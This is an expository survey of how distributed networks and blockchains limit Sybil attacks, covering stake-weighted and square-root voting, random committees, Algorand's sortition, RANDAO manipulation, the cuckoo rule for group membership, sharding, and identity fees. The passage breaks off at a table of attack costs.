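Slashing can also make bribery more expensive. Without it, a validator might accept a small bribe to join an attack, because its own vote would hardly affect whether the currency collapses. If the validator would lose its deposit by joining, the bribe has to be larger than the deposit.

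### Linear, concave and convex weights

A validator gains no votes by splitting its deposit under these protocols, because its votes are proportional to its stake. Other rules can reward splitting or pooling. If an identity with w coins gets f(w) votes, someone who divides w coins equally among k identities gets k × f(w/k) votes in total.

Suppose a participant splits w coins equally among k identities. Under a linear rule of one vote per coin, the identities have w votes in total, whatever the value of k. A concave rule has diminishing returns, so splitting increases the total. Under square-root voting, for example, it rises from √w to √(kw). A convex rule has increasing returns, so pooling coins under one identity gives more votes. If votes equal the square of the coins, splitting reduces the total from w² to w²/k.

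For someone with 10,000 coins, the totals are:

| Votes per identity | One identity | 100 identities with 100 coins each |
|---|---|---|
| w (linear) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| √w (concave) | 100 | 1,000 |
| w² (convex) | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Some designers of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote with tokens on a blockchain, support square-root voting. It would give someone with 100 times as many tokens only ten times as many votes. Supporters hoped that transaction fees would make it too expensive to gain votes by spreading tokens over many wallets.

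Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, show that fees don't solve the problem. Suppose each wallet costs c tokens in fees and holds x tokens. The attacker pays x + c tokens for √x votes, and gets the best value when x equals c. A budget of a tokens then buys

a / (2√c)

votes, which is proportional to the budget. If the fee is one token, 10,000 tokens pay for 5,000 wallets with one vote each, compared with 100 votes in a single wallet. Quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes, to 2,500.

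Under any rule based only on wallet balances, an attacker's votes provably grow at least in proportion to its budget, as long as the cost per wallet is fixed. A fee that increased with each additional wallet could prevent this, but the system would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

Bennett and colleagues estimated the cost of an attack by recalculating the ten most recent completed votes in each of five DAOs under different voting rules. To match all the votes cast in Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need an average of $302.6 million under the linear rule but $74,900 under square-root voting.

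The same $74,900 in a single wallet would buy only about 1/259 of the necessary votes. Because votes grow with the square root of the tokens, an attacker limited to one wallet would need about 259² times as much money, or roughly $5 billion. Square-root voting would therefore make this attack much more expensive if each person had only one wallet, but it makes the attack thousands of times cheaper if people can have unlimited wallets.

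These estimates assume that honest voters keep their tokens in the same wallets and that nobody else opposes the attacker. If honest voters also split their tokens, an attack would cost more, but the system would be close to linear voting with extra fees. Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring proposals to pass a second vote under the linear rule, so that an attacker would still need as much money as before.

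### Validators and operators

In Ethereum, voting power is proportional to stake only above the minimum deposit. Two people with 16 ether each cannot vote separately, but they can run a validator together. The minimum therefore encourages pooling, as does the convenience of letting someone else run the machine.

BeInCrypto reported that by early February 2026, the largest staking service, Lido, accounted for 24 percent of all staked ether. The exchange Binance had 9.15 percent and another staking service, Ether.fi, had 6.3 percent. Together, the three had more than the one third needed to stop blocks from becoming final. A further 27 percent belonged to unidentified holders, who could be thousands of separate people or a few large holders.

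The number of validators is a poor measure of how stake is divided among operators. Ethereum used to cap a validator's weight at 32 ether, so large operators had to run thousands of validators. The Pectra upgrade raised the cap to 2,048 ether. In July 2026 Lido began merging more than 265,000 of its validators. It expected this to reduce Ethereum's total from about 880,000 to about 628,000, though the same operators would still control the same stake.

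Those 265,000 validators held over 8 million ether and belonged to just 34 operators, an average of about 7,800 identities each, according to The Defiant's *Lido Unveils Curated Module v2 in Ethereum Staking Overhaul*. The Block reported that one company, Bitmine, had staked 5.07 million ether by late September, nearly 12 percent of the total. Bitmine would have had the same voting power whether it spread this stake over about 158,000 validators under the old cap or fewer than 2,500 under the new one.

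Counting Lido as a single entity may exaggerate the danger, since its operators run their own machines and would have to cooperate in an attack. But validators with different owners can fail together if they use the same software. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* warns that a bug in a program used by most validators could make an incorrect chain final.

Pooling also weakens slashing, because the operator who signs the votes may not own the deposit. If Lido's operators attacked Ethereum, much of the loss would fall on customers who had no say in the attack. The July upgrade addresses this by requiring the operators, for the first time, to put up some of their own capital.

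## When can a small random committee stand in for everyone?

Weighting participants by stake makes a fault bound meaningful again, but agreement still takes many messages. In a typical protocol every member sends a message to every other, so 10,000 members exchange about 100 million messages in one round of voting. A random committee of a few hundred can vote on everyone's behalf if the population has comfortably fewer faulty members than the protocol tolerates, and if attackers can't find out who is on the committee in time to exploit it.

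### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose 20 percent of a large population is faulty, and a committee fails if at least a third of its members are. The chance that a committee of n members fails is

P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n/3 (rounded up) to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n.

A committee of 100 has 20 faulty members on average and fails if it has 34 or more, which happens about once in 1,360 draws. A committee of 1,000 has 200 on average and fails if it has 334 or more, which happens about twice in 10²³ draws. The larger committee is so much safer because the margin between the average and the failure threshold grows from 14 members to 134, while the typical variation between draws grows only from 4 to about 13.

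The committee has to be larger if the population's faulty share is closer to one third. To keep the chance of failure at one in a billion, the approximate sizes are:

| Faulty share of the population | Committee size |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 20% | 375 |
| 25% | 1,050 |
| 30% | 7,000 |
| 32% | 44,000 |

As the share of faulty processes nears the threshold a committee can tolerate, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the committee size required. In a small network, the committee may have to include almost everyone. *QScale* (2025) calculates that, for a high level of security, committees drawn from 1,000 processes need 130 members to withstand 10 percent faults, 360 for 20 percent and 840 for 30 percent.

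A random committee has, on average, the same faulty share as the population. Larger committees match that share more closely, so they are more likely to fail if it is already too high. If 40 percent of the population is faulty, a committee of ten has a 38 percent chance that less than one third of its members are faulty, but a committee of 1,000 has less than one chance in 100,000. Sampling also doesn't stop Sybil attacks, so the draw has to be weighted by stake or another scarce resource.

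### Repeated draws

Even a small chance of failure matters if a network draws committees often enough. *Wonderboom* (2026) counts at least 64 committees in each of Ethereum's 7,200 daily time slots, or 460,800 a day. At that rate, a one in 1,360 chance of failure per committee would mean about 340 failures a day, while a one in a billion chance would mean about one every six years.

Ethereum's committees have at least 128 members. *Distance-Preserving Digests* (2026) calculates that if 30 percent of validators are faulty, about 21 percent of 128-member committees will have more than a third faulty members. Such a committee can't make a decision by itself, however. According to eth2book's *Part 3*, an annotated version of Ethereum's specification, the network decides which blocks are final by pooling the votes of all the committees in an epoch, which together include every active validator.

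The minimum of 128 members is meant to stop attackers from getting two thirds of a committee, which would let them censor the other members' votes. For an attacker with a third of the validators, the formula gives about a 6 in 10¹⁵ chance of capturing any given committee. *Wonderboom* uses a much higher figure, 1.45 in 100,000, which would mean more than six captured committees a day. A committee of 128 would fail that often only if attackers had nearly half the validators.

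### Why the draw has to be secret

The calculation assumes that attackers choose whom to corrupt before the draw. An adaptive adversary chooses while the protocol is running, so it can wait until the committee is published and then corrupt its members. If a network of 10,000 publishes a committee of 375, an attacker can control a third of the committee by corrupting only 125 members, or 1.25 percent of the network.

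Slow attacks are less of a problem if committees change quickly. Some designs choose a group of servers for a day at a time, which is safe only if breaking into them takes longer than a day. A better defence is to keep members' names secret until they have done their job.

Agreement can be very slow when members can't keep secrets from the attacker. In *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, Efron (2026) studied an attacker who sees everything, including the other members' private random choices. If this attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of the members, the expected number of rounds in the worst case grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, even in a synchronous network.

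### Algorand's lottery

Algorand lets people privately run a lottery for their own committee seats and prove the result afterwards. Chen and Micali's *Algorand* (2016) calls this cryptographic sortition, after the practice of choosing officials or juries by lot. In *Algorand* (2017), Gilad, Hemo and colleagues developed the idea into a working system.

Suppose there are a million coins, the committee should have about 2,000 seats, and Alice owns 1,000 coins.

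1. Everyone starts with the same public random number, called the seed, and the number of the current round and step.
2. Alice's computer puts these and her private key into a verifiable random function. This produces a random-looking number and a proof. Only Alice can calculate the number, and her key gives only one number for each input, but anyone can use her public key to check the proof.
3. The number determines how many seats Alice gets. Each coin has a 0.2 percent chance of winning a seat, so she can expect two on average. If her number is in the lowest 13.5 percent of the possible range, she gets none. If it is in the next 27 percent, she gets one, and so on.
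4. If Alice has won a seat, she broadcasts her vote with the proof. Until then, nobody else knows that she is on the committee.
5. Everyone draws again for the next step, so taking over Alice's computer no longer gives an attacker any special influence over the decision.

Members can be replaced this often because they don't need any private information from earlier steps. Everyone can follow the public votes and is ready to take over. Cryptographers call such protocols YOSO, for "you only speak once". The design suits voting, but tasks that require a committee to keep a secret are harder, because its members have to pass the secret to successors whose names they don't know.

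An attacker who breaks into Alice's computer just after she votes could use her key to sign a conflicting vote for the same step. To prevent this, Alice can sign with a temporary key and erase it before sending her vote. Gilad and colleagues left this for future work, but Algorand's current specification relies on members erasing these keys.

### Splitting coins doesn't change the odds

Splitting coins among accounts gives no advantage, just as splitting mining machines among identities gives none in Bitcoin. The chance that none of Alice's 1,000 coins wins a seat is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5 percent. If she splits them evenly among ten accounts, the chance is still (0.998¹⁰⁰)¹⁰, or 13.5 percent. Her chance of winning any given number of seats is also unchanged, because each coin effectively has its own lottery ticket, whichever account holds it.

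If an attacker could create keys after seeing the seed, it could keep generating them until one won many seats, then move its coins to that key. Algorand therefore uses only keys and balances from well before the seed was known, perhaps a day or a week earlier. But some voters may have sold their coins since then and no longer care what happens to the currency.

Ouroboros Praos, a later version of Ouroboros, holds a similar private lottery to choose who may add a block in each time slot. Someone with a share α of the stake wins with probability 1 − (1 − f)^α, where f is the chance that a slot has any winner. If the owner splits α into α₁ and α₂, the chance that both parts lose is

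(1 − f)^α₁ × (1 − f)^α₂ = (1 − f)^α

which is the chance that the undivided stake would have lost. This rule is concave, yet splitting doesn't help as it does under square-root voting. The two parts would have a higher combined number of wins, but sometimes they would both win the same slot, which counts only once here.

### How large Algorand's committees are

Gilad and colleagues assumed that honest users own at least 80 percent of the money. For ordinary steps, they chose an expected committee size of 2,000 and required 1,370 votes for a decision. For the step that makes a decision final, they chose an expected size of 10,000 and required 7,400 votes.

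These committees are much larger than the 375 in the table for the same faulty share, partly because they have to meet two conditions. The honest members must be able to reach 1,370 votes on their own, and attackers must be unable to split the honest members in half and bring both halves to 1,370. An ordinary committee has on average 1,600 honest seats and 400 faulty ones, so half of the honest members plus all the attackers have 1,200 votes. The actual numbers vary because each coin's draw is independent, but the chance of breaking either condition is at most 5 in a billion.

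The present network uses different numbers. Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*, describe seven types of committee, and Algorand's specification still had the same sizes in June 2026:

| Committee | Expected seats | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | 20 | none |
| Soft | 2,990 | 2,267 |
| Cert | 1,500 | 1,112 |
| Next | 5,000 | 3,838 |
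| Late | 500 | 320 |
| Redo | 2,400 | 1,768 |
| Down | 6,000 | 4,560 |

The first committee proposes blocks, the soft committee chooses one and the cert committee confirms it. If this takes too long, the other committees help everyone start another attempt. The designers still assume that attackers have at most 20 percent of the stake.

Under that assumption, Benhamouda and colleagues prove that the chance that attackers get too many seats on any of these committees is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt. They also prove that honest participants never confirm conflicting blocks unless certain rare events occur.

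Benhamouda and colleagues have weaker results on whether the network keeps making progress. The down committee has 4,800 honest seats on average and needs 4,560 votes, a margin of only 240. If the attackers refuse to vote, the committee could fall short about once in 4,000 attempts. Benhamouda and colleagues also couldn't establish a strong guarantee of progress on a partially synchronous network. A committee that falls short causes a delay only if the other routes to a new attempt fail too, so these results don't mean that Algorand is likely to stop. But requiring so many votes to prevent conflicting decisions does make a committee more likely to fall short.

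### Erased keys and separate lotteries

Erasing keys has the same weakness here as it does against long-range attacks, since nobody can check that it has happened. Benhamouda and colleagues' security proof also requires a new key after every message, but Algorand's software changes keys only after a whole iteration of the protocol. The researchers suggest this shortcut is reasonable because breaking into a computer takes time.

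*Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid relying on erasure by holding a separate lottery for each option when members choose between 0 and 1. Suppose Alice wins the right to vote for 0 and an attacker then takes over her computer. Her win doesn't make her any more likely to have the right to vote for 1, so the attacker gains no advantage by corrupting her instead of another member.

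Suppose a network has 10,000 members, of whom 2,000 are faulty, and each member holds one lottery ticket for voting 0 and another for voting 1. Each ticket has a 15 percent chance of winning. If everyone voted for the same option, the committee would have 1,500 members on average, and a decision needs two-thirds of that number, or 1,000 votes. When the honest members use one ticket each and the faulty members use both, they enter 12,000 tickets in total and cast about 1,800 winning votes. Two conflicting decisions would need 2,000 votes, which is unlikely and becomes exponentially less likely as the committee grows. If the same winning ticket were valid for either option, an attacker could corrupt all the members who had just voted for 0 and produce an equally large vote for 1.

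These lotteries require participants to know one another's public keys beforehand. Abraham and colleagues prove that, without this preparation, a protocol in which only C members broadcast messages can't reliably withstand C adaptive corruptions. A small committee therefore can't replace the membership list. In Algorand, the blockchain provides the list, along with each key's stake.

### If attackers can withdraw messages

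Secret committees also depend on messages reaching their recipients once sent. An attacker who controls the routers near many members might see a vote leaving a computer, take over that computer and delete the vote before anyone else receives it. An attacker who can corrupt 3,000 of a network's 10,000 members could delete every vote from a committee of 375 this way.

Abraham and colleagues prove that no way of choosing the committee avoids this. Suppose an attacker can corrupt f members, and a commander has to send everyone an order. Suppose also that the protocol uses so few messages that some member, Bob, probably receives at most f/2 of them.

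1. In one situation, the commander is honest and orders 0. Bob is faulty and ignores the first f/2 messages he receives. The honest members have to obey the commander and settle on 0.
2. In another, Bob is honest, but the attacker corrupts each of the first f/2 members who try to send him a message and deletes those messages. The others see what they saw before, so they settle on 0. Bob has heard nothing and has to guess.

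If Bob tends to guess 0, the attacker can use the same trick when the order is 1. To succeed with probability 3/4 + ε, honest members therefore have to send at least (εf)² messages on average. If f is a fixed fraction of the network, the number of messages grows with the square of the network's size, which committees were supposed to prevent.

The bound applies even to protocols that use proof of work, and to attackers who only block messages. *Validated Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience and Asymptotically Optimal Time* (2018) extends a similar bound to asynchronous networks, where an attacker can delay a message while corrupting its sender.

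Benhamouda and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers can't withdraw messages. This assumption is usually reasonable for votes sent over the internet, because a vote fits into a single packet and spreads quickly through many machines. It is less certain for blocks, which are too large for one packet. Gilad and colleagues acknowledge that a very fast attacker could see the first part of a block and knock its sender offline before the rest has left. They argue that an attacker who can react within a few seconds could probably disrupt the network anyway.

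### Influencing the random draw

The lottery is fair only if attackers can't choose the seed. Ethereum's source of random numbers, called RANDAO, gives them some influence over it. Each validator that proposes a block adds a signature, which the software mixes into the running random value. A validator has only one valid signature for each epoch, a period of 32 slots, so it can't try different ones, but it can keep its signature out by withholding its block.

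*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that someone who controls the last two slots of an epoch can calculate all four possible RANDAO results, one for each choice of which blocks to publish. In general, controlling the last k slots gives a choice of 2ᵏ results. The result determines who proposes blocks two epochs later, according to *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025).

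An attacker with 20 percent of the stake gets an average of 6.4 of the 32 slots in an epoch. Picking the best of four random draws would raise that average to nearly nine, but the attacker might have to give up one or two blocks to get that draw. The net gain is modest if all blocks are worth the same. However, validators can earn much more from some blocks by choosing which transactions to include and in what order, and *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) develops a method for finding the attacker's best strategy when block values differ in this way. An attacker could also sell its influence over the draw. "Bribers, Bribers on The Chain" presents a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, that lets others bid for the result they prefer.

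Capturing a large committee this way is much harder. Being able to choose among 2ᵏ seeds multiplies a small chance of failure by at most 2ᵏ. An attacker with 20 percent of the stake would control all of the last ten slots about once in ten million epochs. Choosing among 1,024 seeds would then raise a one in a billion chance of failure to only about one in a million.

Algorand calculates each new seed by applying the proposer's verifiable random function to the previous seed. If the c highest-ranked proposers in a round are all dishonest, attackers can choose among c + 1 seeds, including the one that results from proposing nothing. They might choose one that also gives them control of the next round. Gilad and colleagues show that the chance of keeping control for k rounds falls exponentially with k as long as honest users have at least two thirds of the money. That chance falls below one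 in 10¹⁸ after 238 blocks if honest users have exactly two thirds of the money, and after 77 if they have three quarters.

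## How can every small group keep an honest majority while members come and go?

A random committee only has to stay mostly honest until it has voted, but large storage networks need groups that last. *Commensal Cuckoo* (Sen and Freedman, 2012) gives the example of a BitTorrent index with a million machines. Castro and Liskov's algorithm would be far too slow if it ran across all of them, because every member takes part in every request. Such a network can instead divide its machines into groups that each run an agreement protocol for their own part of the data.

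All the groups have to keep an honest majority at the same time, because a captured group can delete the data it holds and send false messages to the others.

### How large the groups have to be

In a typical design, every member gets a random position on a circle, and members on the same stretch of the circle form a group. Suppose a network has 1,000 members, 10 percent of them faulty, divided into groups of four that can each tolerate one fault. About 5 percent of random groups would have two or more faulty members, so about 13 of the 250 groups would fail immediately.

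As with random committees, a group's chance of failure falls exponentially with its size. If ten extra members halve that chance, adding ten members to each group compensates for doubling the network's size. Group size therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the network's size. A network of a million members needs groups at most about twice as large as those in a network of a thousand.

In *Making Chord Robust to Byzantine Attacks*, Fiat, Saia and Young describe a network where requests travel from group to group. Members pass a request on only if they received it from a majority of the previous group, so a few faulty members can't forge or block it as long as every group on its route has an honest majority.

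### Rejoining until the position is right

Random positions spread attackers evenly across groups if each member receives a position only once. In a join-leave attack, an attacker's members repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names to get new positions until they gather in one group.

Suppose 10,000 honest members form 100 groups of 100, and an attacker has 101 identities. If each identity were randomly assigned to a group only once, each group would get about one of them. But the attacker can pick a target group and make every identity that lands elsewhere leave and rejoin. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, so an identity needs 100 attempts on average. After about 10,100 joins, the attacker's 101 identities outnumber the target group's 100 honest members, although they make up only 1 percent of the network. At one join per second, this takes less than three hours.

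Larger groups don't make the attack take longer. With g groups of s honest members each, the attacker needs about s successes, and each success takes about g attempts. The total is about sg attempts, which is the number of honest members in the network. *How to Spread Adversarial Nodes?* (Scheideler, 2005) proves that the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

The attacker never needs more than 101 identities at once, so the attack would work even if each identity had to run on a separate machine. Some networks calculate a member's position from its IP address, but an attacker with many addresses can try them one after another.

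Giving everyone a new position after each join would prevent the attack, but it would take an enormous amount of work. Awerbuch and Scheideler (2004) proposed a scheme that takes less work, called Group Spreading, in which every member has to rejoin after a certain time. Scheideler objected that members keep moving even when nobody is attacking. He wanted a rule that moves members only when somebody joins.

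### Moving two members is enough

Scheideler's rule, called k-rotation, gives the newcomer the position of a random existing member. That member takes the position of another random member, and so on, until k − 1 members have lost their positions. The last of them gets a new random position.

If k is 2, so that each newcomer displaces one member, the attacker still wins. The newcomers are the attacker's own identities, so whenever one displaces another from the target group, it takes that identity's place. The number of attacker identities in the group can therefore rise but hardly ever falls.

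If k is 3, the first displaced member is usually honest, and it can take an attacker's position in the target group. This one extra move protects every group as long as honest members outnumber attackers by more than three to one. The margin can still be narrow. When honest members outnumber attackers four to one, attackers make up 20 percent of the network, but under Scheideler's formula they can make up as much as about 47 percent of a group.

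### The cuckoo rule

Awerbuch and Scheideler proposed the cuckoo rule in 2006. They describe it again in *Robust Random Number Generation for Peer-to-Peer Systems*. With positions numbered from 0 to 1 and n honest members, a join works as follows:

1. The network draws a random position for the newcomer and places it there.
2. It finds the short stretch of length about k/n that contains this position. The stretches are fixed in advance and contain about k honest members each on average.
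3. It moves every existing member of that stretch to a new random position. These members don't displace anyone else.

Suppose there are εn attackers. Awerbuch and Scheideler prove that if

ε < 1 − 1/k

every group of logarithmic size very probably keeps an honest majority. This holds for any number of rejoins up to a polynomial in n, meaning n raised to some fixed power.

A rough calculation gives the condition above. A stretch contains about k honest members and, if the attackers were spread evenly, would also contain εk attackers. The latest newcomer adds one more attacker, so honest members are in the majority if εk + 1 < k. If attackers must make up less than a third of each group, they must number less than half the honest members, so εk + 1 < k/2. This gives ε < 1/2 − 1/k, the condition Sen and Freedman report for that case.

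Because ε compares attackers with honest members, the limits are lower when expressed as a share of the whole network:

| k | Limit for an honest majority in each group | Limit for under one third faulty in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 20% |
| 6 | 45% | 25% |
| 12 | 48% | 29% |

Moving bystanders makes it hard for the attacker to keep its gains. In the network with 100 groups, only one join in 100 lands in the target group. If k is 4, those 100 joins displace about 400 members, about four of whom land in the target group. If attackers make up 1 percent of the network, nearly all the displaced members who land there are honest. When an attacker lands in the target group, it may displace attackers who arrived earlier.

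### Who draws the random positions?

The cuckoo rule needs random numbers that attackers can't choose, and an open network has no trusted authority to draw them. If members of a group each committed to a secret number, then revealed and combined them, an attacker that revealed last could withhold its number if it disliked the result, much as Ethereum's validators can with RANDAO. It could repeat this, without displacing anyone, until it got the position it wanted.

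Awerbuch and Scheideler reduce this problem by drawing numbers in batches. Each of the m members of a group supervises one draw, and only the supervisor can spoil it after learning the result. Members can also exclude others who cause draws to fail, but each may accuse only one. With t attackers in the group, at least m − 2t of the draws succeed, and the network applies a version of the cuckoo rule for each. The attackers still have some influence, but too little to concentrate their identities in one group. The method works only if fewer than a sixth of the group are attackers, a much stricter requirement than an honest majority.

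### Group size and lifetime in practice

The theorem shows that groups of logarithmic size are enough, but the constant multiplying the logarithm could be large. Sen and Freedman simulated networks of 512 to 8,192 members to measure how large groups need to be. They counted a network as safe if every group stayed under one third faulty through 100,000 rejoins in three consecutive trials.

With 1 percent of members faulty, networks of 2,048 or more needed an average group size of at least 256. The largest network had only about 82 attackers, too few to make up a third of an average group even if they had all been in the same one. The failures therefore suggest that some groups had become much smaller than average.

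Sen and Freedman also tested groups of 64, which they considered perhaps the practical upper limit for agreement protocols. The table shows the largest faulty share that networks survived under the original rule and under Sen and Freedman's modified version:

| Members | Cuckoo rule | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| 1,024 | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.4% | 6.9% |
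| 8,192 | 0.2% | 6.5% |

At 8,192 members, the original rule could withstand only about 16 attackers. Slightly more attackers made a network fail much sooner. In one simulation of this size, with k = 4 and about 5 percent of members faulty, a group failed within about 1,800 rejoins.

Two chance effects were responsible. First, each join should have displaced about four members, but because it emptied a whole stretch of the circle, members became more unevenly spaced over time, and the number displaced eventually ranged from none to 18. Second, attackers sometimes joined the same group several times in quick succession, before enough displaced members had arrived from elsewhere to dilute them.

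The modified rule, called commensal cuckoo, removes much of this variation. A group refuses a newcomer unless at least k − 1 displaced members have joined it since it last accepted a newcomer. A refused newcomer must draw another position. When a group accepts a newcomer, it displaces a number of randomly chosen members proportional to its size. If k is 4 and the average group has 64 members, a group of 96 displaces six and a group of 32 displaces two, so group sizes move back towards the average.

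Refusing newcomers allows a different attack. Displaced attackers could leave the network instead of moving to their new groups, until no group had received enough arrivals to accept anyone. To prevent this, Sen and Freedman count displaced members as having arrived even if they never appear.

In the largest network, the modified rule tolerated 32 times as many faulty members as the original. If groups can survive whenever fewer than half their members are faulty, the modified rule tolerated 16.6 percent faulty members, or 41 times as many as the original. But Sen and Freedman didn't publish a proof of its safety, and an attacker rejoining once per second would make 100,000 rejoins in only about 28 hours.

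### When the network grows or shrinks

The cuckoo rule's theorem applies to a network whose size stays roughly constant. If a network grows from a thousand members to a million, it needs at least 500 times as many groups, each up to twice as large.

Fiat and colleagues allow honest members to join and leave many times, and use Scheideler's rule with k = 3 to place newcomers. Their guarantee holds only while the total number of joins by attackers stays below a quarter of the network's minimum size. For a network that never falls below 10,000 members, that limit is 2,500 joins, which one machine rejoining every second would reach in about 42 minutes.

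*On Dynamic Distributed Computing* (2012) handles large changes in the network's size by splitting groups that become too large and dissolving those that become too small, whose members then rejoin the network. When a member leaves, its group exchanges its remaining members with other groups, which then exchange theirs too. Every group very probably stays more than two thirds honest through a polynomial number of joins and departures, as long as the attackers' share of the network is below one third by some fixed margin.

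An attacker can also gain a majority by forcing honest members out. If a group has 100 honest members and 20 attackers, flooding 81 of the honest machines with traffic leaves only 19 honest members against the 20 attackers. *Scalable and Secure Aggregation in Distributed Networks* (2011) adapts an extension of the cuckoo rule that reshuffles a short stretch of positions after each departure. Like the original rule, it assumes that the network starts with only honest members.

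Recovering from a failure is difficult because the groups have to do the reshuffling themselves, and most methods rely on their honest majorities to do it correctly. *OverChain* (2022) criticises existing methods for this and proposes coordinating the groups through a blockchain to make recovery easier.

None of these rules limits how many identities an attacker can have. Fiat and colleagues note that their network offers no protection against Sybil attacks. Reshuffling can spread an attacker's identities evenly across groups, but something else, such as a charge for each join, has to keep their overall share low.

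### Very small groups

Groups can be smaller if the network can tolerate a few failures. *Tiny Groups Tackle Byzantine Adversaries* (2017) uses proof of work to limit the number of identities and reduces group size until it is proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of the network's size. If the constant of proportionality is one, increasing the network from a thousand members to a million adds about one member to each group.

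However, a small share of the groups will have faulty majorities. If 20 percent of members are faulty, about 2 percent of random groups of nine will have at least five faulty members. A request that passes through ten random groups of this size has about an 18 percent chance of reaching at least one with a faulty majority. A storage network might cope by keeping copies in several groups and sending requests along several routes, but relying on these measures would be dangerous in a payment system where a single group with a faulty majority could approve false payments.

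### Blockchains divided into shards

Some blockchains process more payments by dividing the network into groups called shards, each of which keeps its own part of the ledger and approves its own transactions. An attacker who controls one shard could approve conflicting payments.

*OmniLedger* (Kokoris-Kogias, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2018) uses shards that tolerate just under one third faulty members. Each shard needs about 70 members if 12.5 percent of the network is faulty, and about 600 if 25 percent is faulty. By the binomial formula for random committees, a given shard's chance of failing is between two and three in a million in both cases.

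*RapidChain* (Zamani, Movahedi and Raykova, 2018) tolerates a larger faulty share with smaller groups. In its main example, 4,000 participants, up to a third of them faulty, form 16 groups of 250. The groups can be this small because each tolerates just under half its members being faulty, which requires a synchronous network inside the group. If message delays were unpredictable, the limit would drop to one-third and many of the groups would fail.

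Zamani and colleagues calculate that the network would survive for more than 4,500 years on average. The binomial formula gives a similar figure. There is about a 4 in 100 million chance that at least half of a group's members are faulty, so the chance that at least one of the 16 groups fails is about 6 in 10 million. With a new draw every day, a group would fail about once in 4,300 years.

Redrawing the shards uses a lot of bandwidth, because members who change shards have to download the new shard's records. With 16 shards, a complete redraw moves about 15 of every 16 members. OmniLedger redraws its shards periodically, perhaps once a day, but replaces members in small batches so that those who remain can keep processing payments.

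RapidChain moves fewer members by adapting the cuckoo rule. Newcomers go to random groups in the half with the largest number of active members, and a fixed number of existing members from every group move to random groups in the other half. But the 4,300-year estimate is based on a fresh random draw of groups each day, and Sen and Freedman's simulations suggest that partial reshuffling can produce much worse groups than a fresh draw would.

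### What an attacker can still choose

Groups can keep an honest majority without being random. Haeupler and Paramonov (2026), in *Maintaining Random Assignments under Adversarial Dynamics*, point out that the cuckoo and rotation rules still let an attacker place a single identity in any chosen group by having it rejoin until it lands there. An attacker can also gather several chosen identities in a particular group, as long as they number less than 1/k of the average group size. With k at 4 and groups of 100, that allows up to 24 identities. They couldn't outvote the others, but they could read whatever data the group stores or, if the group divides a secret among its members, combine their shares of it.

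A method called proactive resampling moves each newcomer again after 2 further steps, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, so an attacker that reaches its chosen group soon has to leave it. At any given time, the chance that a particular member is in a particular group is at most about log n times the chance in a fresh draw.

Haeupler and Paramonov found that proactive resampling can fail if the attacker can also change the odds of each draw, for instance by removing some of the options. The attacker waits until a bad outcome is likely for one member, triggers a draw for that member, and then does the same for the next. Haeupler and Paramonov used this attack to disprove a published guarantee for a related problem, the assignment of jobs to machines. Their own methods redraw many assignments at the same time, so the current assignments were drawn at only a few different times.

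These new methods apply to many more problems than the cuckoo rule, but their guarantees are too weak for them to replace it. They very probably keep the number of attackers in a group within a factor of about log n of what a fresh draw would produce. If a fresh draw would put at most 20 attackers in a group of 100, even a factor of three would allow 60, a majority.

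## What should an identity cost, and who ends up paying?

One way to limit how many identities an attacker holds is to charge for each one. Even when identities are free, honest newcomers are at a disadvantage because established members have good reason to distrust anyone without a history.

### The price of free names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large community whose members can drop a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. In each round, members meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Newcomers replace some of the members after every round, and everyone can look up how each name has behaved.

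If nobody could change names, members could welcome newcomers and punish only cheats, but when new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. Members could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after any offence, but a single malicious member or honest mistake would then end all cooperation.

It is safer to make newcomers pay dues, which means they accept that established members will sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the members leave each round. An established member who cheats gains 1 point and has a 90 percent chance of still being there in the next round, so to deter cheating, starting again as a newcomer must make them lose at least 1.11 points. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, this requires established members to cheat in about 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers. The pair gets 1 point in total instead of 2 in each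 of those meetings, and overall the community loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would produce.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than distrusting newcomers until they build a good record. Honest newcomers are distrusted too, because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new names. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

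An entry fee can replace these dues, since a cheat who changes names has to pay it again. If participants all stay about equally long and the operator divides the fees equally among them, they get back on average what they paid. In an open network, however, a Sybil attacker would collect a share for each of its identities.

### Fees, recurring charges and deposits

An attacker who holds m identities for time t pays:

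- mF if each identity costs a one-time fee F
- mrt if each identity costs r per unit of time
- mDit if each identity requires a refundable deposit D that could have earned interest at rate i elsewhere, plus mD if the attacker forfeits the deposits.

Take the earlier network of 100 honest members, where an attacker needs 50 identities to reach one third. Compare a one-time fee of $12, a charge of $1 a month, and a $300 deposit when interest rates are 4 percent. Each costs an honest member $12 over the first year. With simple interest, the attacker pays:

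| Price per identity | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
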